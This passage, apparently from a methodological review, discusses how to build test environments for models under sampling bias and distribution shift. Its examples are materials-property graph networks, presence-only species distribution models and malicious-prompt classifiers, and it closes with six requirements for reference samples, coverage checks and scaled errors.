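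*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) gives a further reason for caution, having tested 15 detection methods on the internal features of graph networks trained on materials. Each method had to separate materials like those in training from a held-out chemical or structural category. Across 264 settings, the best method had an average AUC of only 0.531, close to guessing.

Part of this failure may come from easy splits. The networks had higher errors on the held-out category in only 153 of the 264 settings, so in the other 42% the category was no harder to predict. Where the error did rise, detection tended to be better for larger increases.

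The networks may also discard the information that would reveal the shift. On three of the five prediction tasks, even classifiers trained with the correct category labels did no better than chance, including when the two groups differed substantially in composition. This result needs replication because it is surprising for networks that receive the identity of every atom. Still, it suggests running the coverage check twice, once on the model's internal features and once on a fixed description of composition and structure. A material that looks covered only in the first check may differ in a way that the model's features don't capture.

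### Harder splits and comparable errors

*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MatUQ, a benchmark with more demanding splits and 1,375 tests from six datasets. Some tests leave out a cluster of similar crystals, and others leave out a few isolated ones. The new split, SOAP-LOCO, clusters crystals by the detailed arrangement of atoms around each atom. The table gives the mean absolute error averaged over 12 graph networks, with each row in its own units.

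| Property | Clusters by overall structure | Isolated single crystals | SOAP-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.544 | 1.572 | 0.300 |
| Shear modulus (log scale) | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.159 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.134 | 0.063 | 0.158 |
| Superconducting temperature | 14.1 | 7.0 | 76.4 |

SOAP-LOCO produced the highest error on five of the six datasets, but the comparison is biased towards that result. Tan and colleagues chose the number of SOAP-LOCO clusters to maximise error on five datasets, while the older cluster split used 50 clusters for each. The perovskites have only five SOAP-LOCO clusters, so leaving one out removes about a fifth of the data on average, compared with a fiftieth for the older split. Some of the extra error may therefore come from training on fewer crystals.

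As in the mechanics benchmark, the raw errors also hide differences in the spread of the test values. R² corrects for this:

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the test values

The same absolute error can give an excellent or a mediocre R², depending on how much the test values vary. For example, a root mean square error of 0.1 gives an R² of 0.99 if the test values have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.75 if their standard deviation is 0.2.

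Averaging raw errors across properties causes a similar problem. Tan and colleagues report that a training method that also estimates uncertainty reduced error by an average of 70.6% on three datasets. They averaged the errors in refractive index, shear modulus and formation energy, which have different units, and then compared the averages. The separate reductions were 60.3%, 83.3% and 84.5%, which average 76.0%. The baseline errors for six of the seven models also came from an earlier publication, so other differences in training may explain some of the gain.

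A constant offset in a model's predictions lowers R² even when the model ranks every material correctly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ALIGNN's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true energies for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds, despite poor R² scores. The best straight-line correction would raise R² to the square of the correlation, 0.49 for hydrogen and 0.81 for oxygen. Fitting that correction requires some labelled compounds of the missing element, but a chemist who only wants to rank candidates could use the oxygen predictions without correcting them.

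A simple baseline makes scaled errors easier to interpret. In *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, Datta (2026) left out one electro-optic material at a time and compared the model with a rule that always predicts the mean. The model predicted better than the rule on 9 of 13 materials. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 13% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of generalisation.

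### Species records and planned surveys

Ecologists can pair a naturally biased training set with a more representative test set. A species distribution model predicts where a species lives from features of each place, such as climate and terrain. According to *Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models* (2022), the most available data are presence-only records, which show where someone found the species but not where people looked and found nothing.

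A site where the species is absent cannot enter the records, and an occupied site enters only if someone goes there, notices the species and reports it. The selection mechanism therefore depends on both input and label. In the invented region below, the species prefers remote places, while observers tend to stay near roads.

| | Near roads | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Sites with the species | 200 (20%) | 1,600 (40%) |
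| Share of sites visited | 50% | 2% |
| Presence records | 100 | 32 |
| Records per 1,000 sites | 100 | 8 |

Modellers without absence records often compare presence records with random background sites. Here, that comparison would make sites near roads look 12.5 times as suitable as remote ones, although they are half as likely to have the species.

Testing on held-out records would not reveal the mistake. About 76% of the records are near roads, compared with 20% of the background sites, so a rule that ranks roadside sites first has an AUC of 0.78. In a random survey that recorded both presence and absence, 11% of occupied sites and 25% of unoccupied sites would be near roads, and the same rule would have an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

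*Presence-only and Presence-absence Data for Comparing Species Distribution Modeling Methods* (Elith, Graham and colleagues, 2020) provides a dataset with presence-only records for training and independent surveys of presence and absence for evaluation. The bias in the training records comes from the way people actually collected them, so the designers did not have to invent it or fully understand it. By contrast, many tests with hospital or satellite data take both training and test cases from convenience samples.

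Elith and colleagues had already used independent surveys to evaluate models in a 2006 comparison. *Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models* attributes that comparison's influence partly to this choice, and reassesses the field now that old algorithms have been developed further and new ones have appeared. Reusing the same test makes results from different periods comparable. However, the evaluation data are now public, so researchers can tune new methods to them, deliberately or not.

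A survey is a sound reference sample only if its sites represent the region and its observers detect the species reliably. In the invented region, suppose surveyors detect the species at 80% of occupied roadside sites but only 40% of occupied remote ones, where vegetation is denser. They would then record it at 16% of sites in both areas, and its preference for remote places would not show in the data. Repeat visits help because surveyors would detect the species at 64% of occupied remote sites after two independent visits, instead of 40% after one.

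The designer can also measure how much of the error a correction for search effort could remove. Dividing the records per site by the share of sites visited gives the true rates, 10% / 50% = 20% near roads and 0.8% / 2% = 40% in remote areas. In real data, visit rates are usually unknown. Records of other species can stand in for them if the same people would have reported both, but these records show only relative effort, so the correction recovers the ratio of the two areas' rates, not the rates themselves.

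### Texts from known collections

A text classifier often learns from a mixture of datasets, each with its own formatting and subject matter. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts written for language models, and trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from all the datasets, the AUC was 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time lowered the AUC to 0.912.

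The first test was so easy because of how the collection was built. Fomin merged two datasets that shared the same instructions, which left 17. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could label any prompt from these 11 by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. The official test sets that came with some of the datasets did not expose the problem either, since the AUC on them was 0.997.

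On five datasets that contained a substantial share of both classes, the gap between cross-validation and held-out test scores was still 12.5 points, so single-class datasets were only part of the problem. Averaging over all the sources had hidden this gap because some benign datasets were so easy that the classifier scored almost perfectly on both evaluations.

Each dataset's held-out scores come from a different classifier, trained without that dataset. The pooled AUC compares these scores directly, so it can fall because one classifier gives higher scores overall, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. A designer should also report results for each source, using AUC for sources with both classes and the error rate at a fixed threshold for the others.

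Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single source:

retention = lowest value of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets), over every i

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.1, and the feature may be a shortcut to that dataset. The measure can also flag a useful feature if only one dataset contains the relevant kind of prompt. Someone has to read examples to tell these cases apart.

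Holding out a source is a better test than cross-validation, but it does not provide a reference sample, because none of the datasets is a random sample of what a deployed system would receive. To get one, the designer would have to sample incoming texts and have people label them under one rule. If the important class is rare, the designer can sample suspicious texts more heavily, record the sampling probabilities, and weight the results.

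### Requirements for a test environment

These cases support six requirements.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| A documented selection process | It shows which cases could enter the sample and whether weighting can correct the bias |
| A reference sample | Held-out records repeat the collectors' choices |
| A coverage check in the space the model uses | A missing category may still be familiar to the model |
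| Errors scaled to the target's spread | Raw errors are not comparable across groups or properties |
| A line between new inputs and new mechanisms | The two call for different remedies |
| Graded severity | A method that helps under strong bias may do harm under weak bias |

Data selection is easiest to document when an algorithm does the choosing. In active learning, a model picks which compound to simulate or measure next, which makes the training set unrepresentative. Nair and Foppa note that materials scientists have not yet systematically explored importance weighting as a correction. Importance weighting cannot work if the algorithm always takes the top-ranked compound, because the other candidates have no chance of selection.

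A reference sample is feasible when someone can list the target population. A team that plans to screen 100,000 candidate compounds can draw some at random and simulate or measure them before trusting the model on the rest. About 250 independent cases are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. Neighbouring survey sites or variants of one crystal are not independent, so samples that include them need to be larger.

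The designer has to know how the labels were produced to distinguish new inputs from new mechanisms. If one simulation method labels every structure, the relationship between the complete structure and its energy stays fixed, as in the mechanics benchmark. If a model then fails on hydrogen compounds, it fails because the inputs are unfamiliar, and simulating more of these compounds can help.

Changing the simulation method does alter the relationship. Moerman and colleagues tested their models on the energy barriers to lithium ions moving through a crystal. For 1,035 of the 1,656 barriers, the test calculations left out a correction that the training data normally include for certain metals. Every model's median error shifted in the same direction by 62 to 80 meV. On these barriers, models trained on randomly selected subsets seemed to do best on average, at least partly because their errors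 cancelled the mismatch. A benchmark that pooled all the barriers would have mixed the models' errors with a difference in labelling.

Missing variables can have the same effect, as with industry in the employment example. In *Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design*, Liu, Anjah and colleagues (2026) point out that two samples with the same composition and crystal structure can behave differently if manufacturers process them differently. If a model receives only composition and structure, data from a new factory with different processing would appear as a change in P(Y | X).

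Before testing any model, the designer should define the severity of sampling bias by something measurable, such as the density of nearby training data or the difference in visit rates between roadside and remote sites. Choosing the split that produces the largest errors, as MatUQ does, ties severity to the models available at the time. The lowest severity level should have no sampling bias.

Applied tests also have to measure the outcome the decision depends on. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, call a benchmark complete for a decision if cases with the same recorded evidence always require the same action. They used public predictions of formation energy to decide whether a material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeds a given value. These decisions were wrong for 20.3% of materials.

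Measuring the band gap whenever the evidence was ambiguous cut the error rate to 0.128%, but this required measuring it for more than 97% of the materials, so the gain came almost entirely from looking up the right property. The criterion for ambiguity is also strict, since a single exception makes a whole group of cases ambiguous. In a toxicity dataset, 97.9% of the groups were ambiguous, yet choosing the most common answer in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds.

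### Where the requirements conflict

A representative test sample contains few cases of kinds missing from the training data. If such cases make up 5% of the target population, a random sample of 250 will include only about 12 of them, too few to compare models on. The designer can oversample these cases with known probabilities, then report a separate score for them and a weighted average for the whole population.

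Checking coverage in each model's own features can conflict with a fair comparison. A test material may be covered for one network but not for another, so testing each model only on its own uncovered cases would mean using different tests. The designer should use a fixed description of the inputs to choose the same cases for every model. The designer can then report coverage and error separately for each model's own features.

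The strength of a realistic bias is hard to vary. In the invented region, a designer could equalise search effort by discarding 96% of the roadside records, leaving only 4 alongside the 32 remote ones. The designer would also have to cut the fully biased version from 132 records to 36 to keep sample size from affecting the comparison. An artificial sampling rule avoids this loss if the designer starts with a large representative dataset, but the bias may be less realistic.

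Holding out whole sources prevents models from using source-specific cues, but the held-out sources may have new labelling rules as well as new inputs. Having one team relabel a sample from every source would show how much the rules differ.

Publishing the selection probabilities undermines a test of methods meant for people who would not know them, so the designer can keep the probabilities private in that case. If the test is for laboratories that record their own selection rules, the designer should give the probabilities to every method.

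Scaled errors may not match practical needs. When Li and colleagues left out crystals resembling Heusler compounds, a family of metallic alloys, ALIGNN's R² fell to 0.86, but its mean absolute error was still only 0.08 eV per atom. Whether that is good enough depends on the energy differences the chemist needs to distinguish, so the benchmark should also report the error in physical units.
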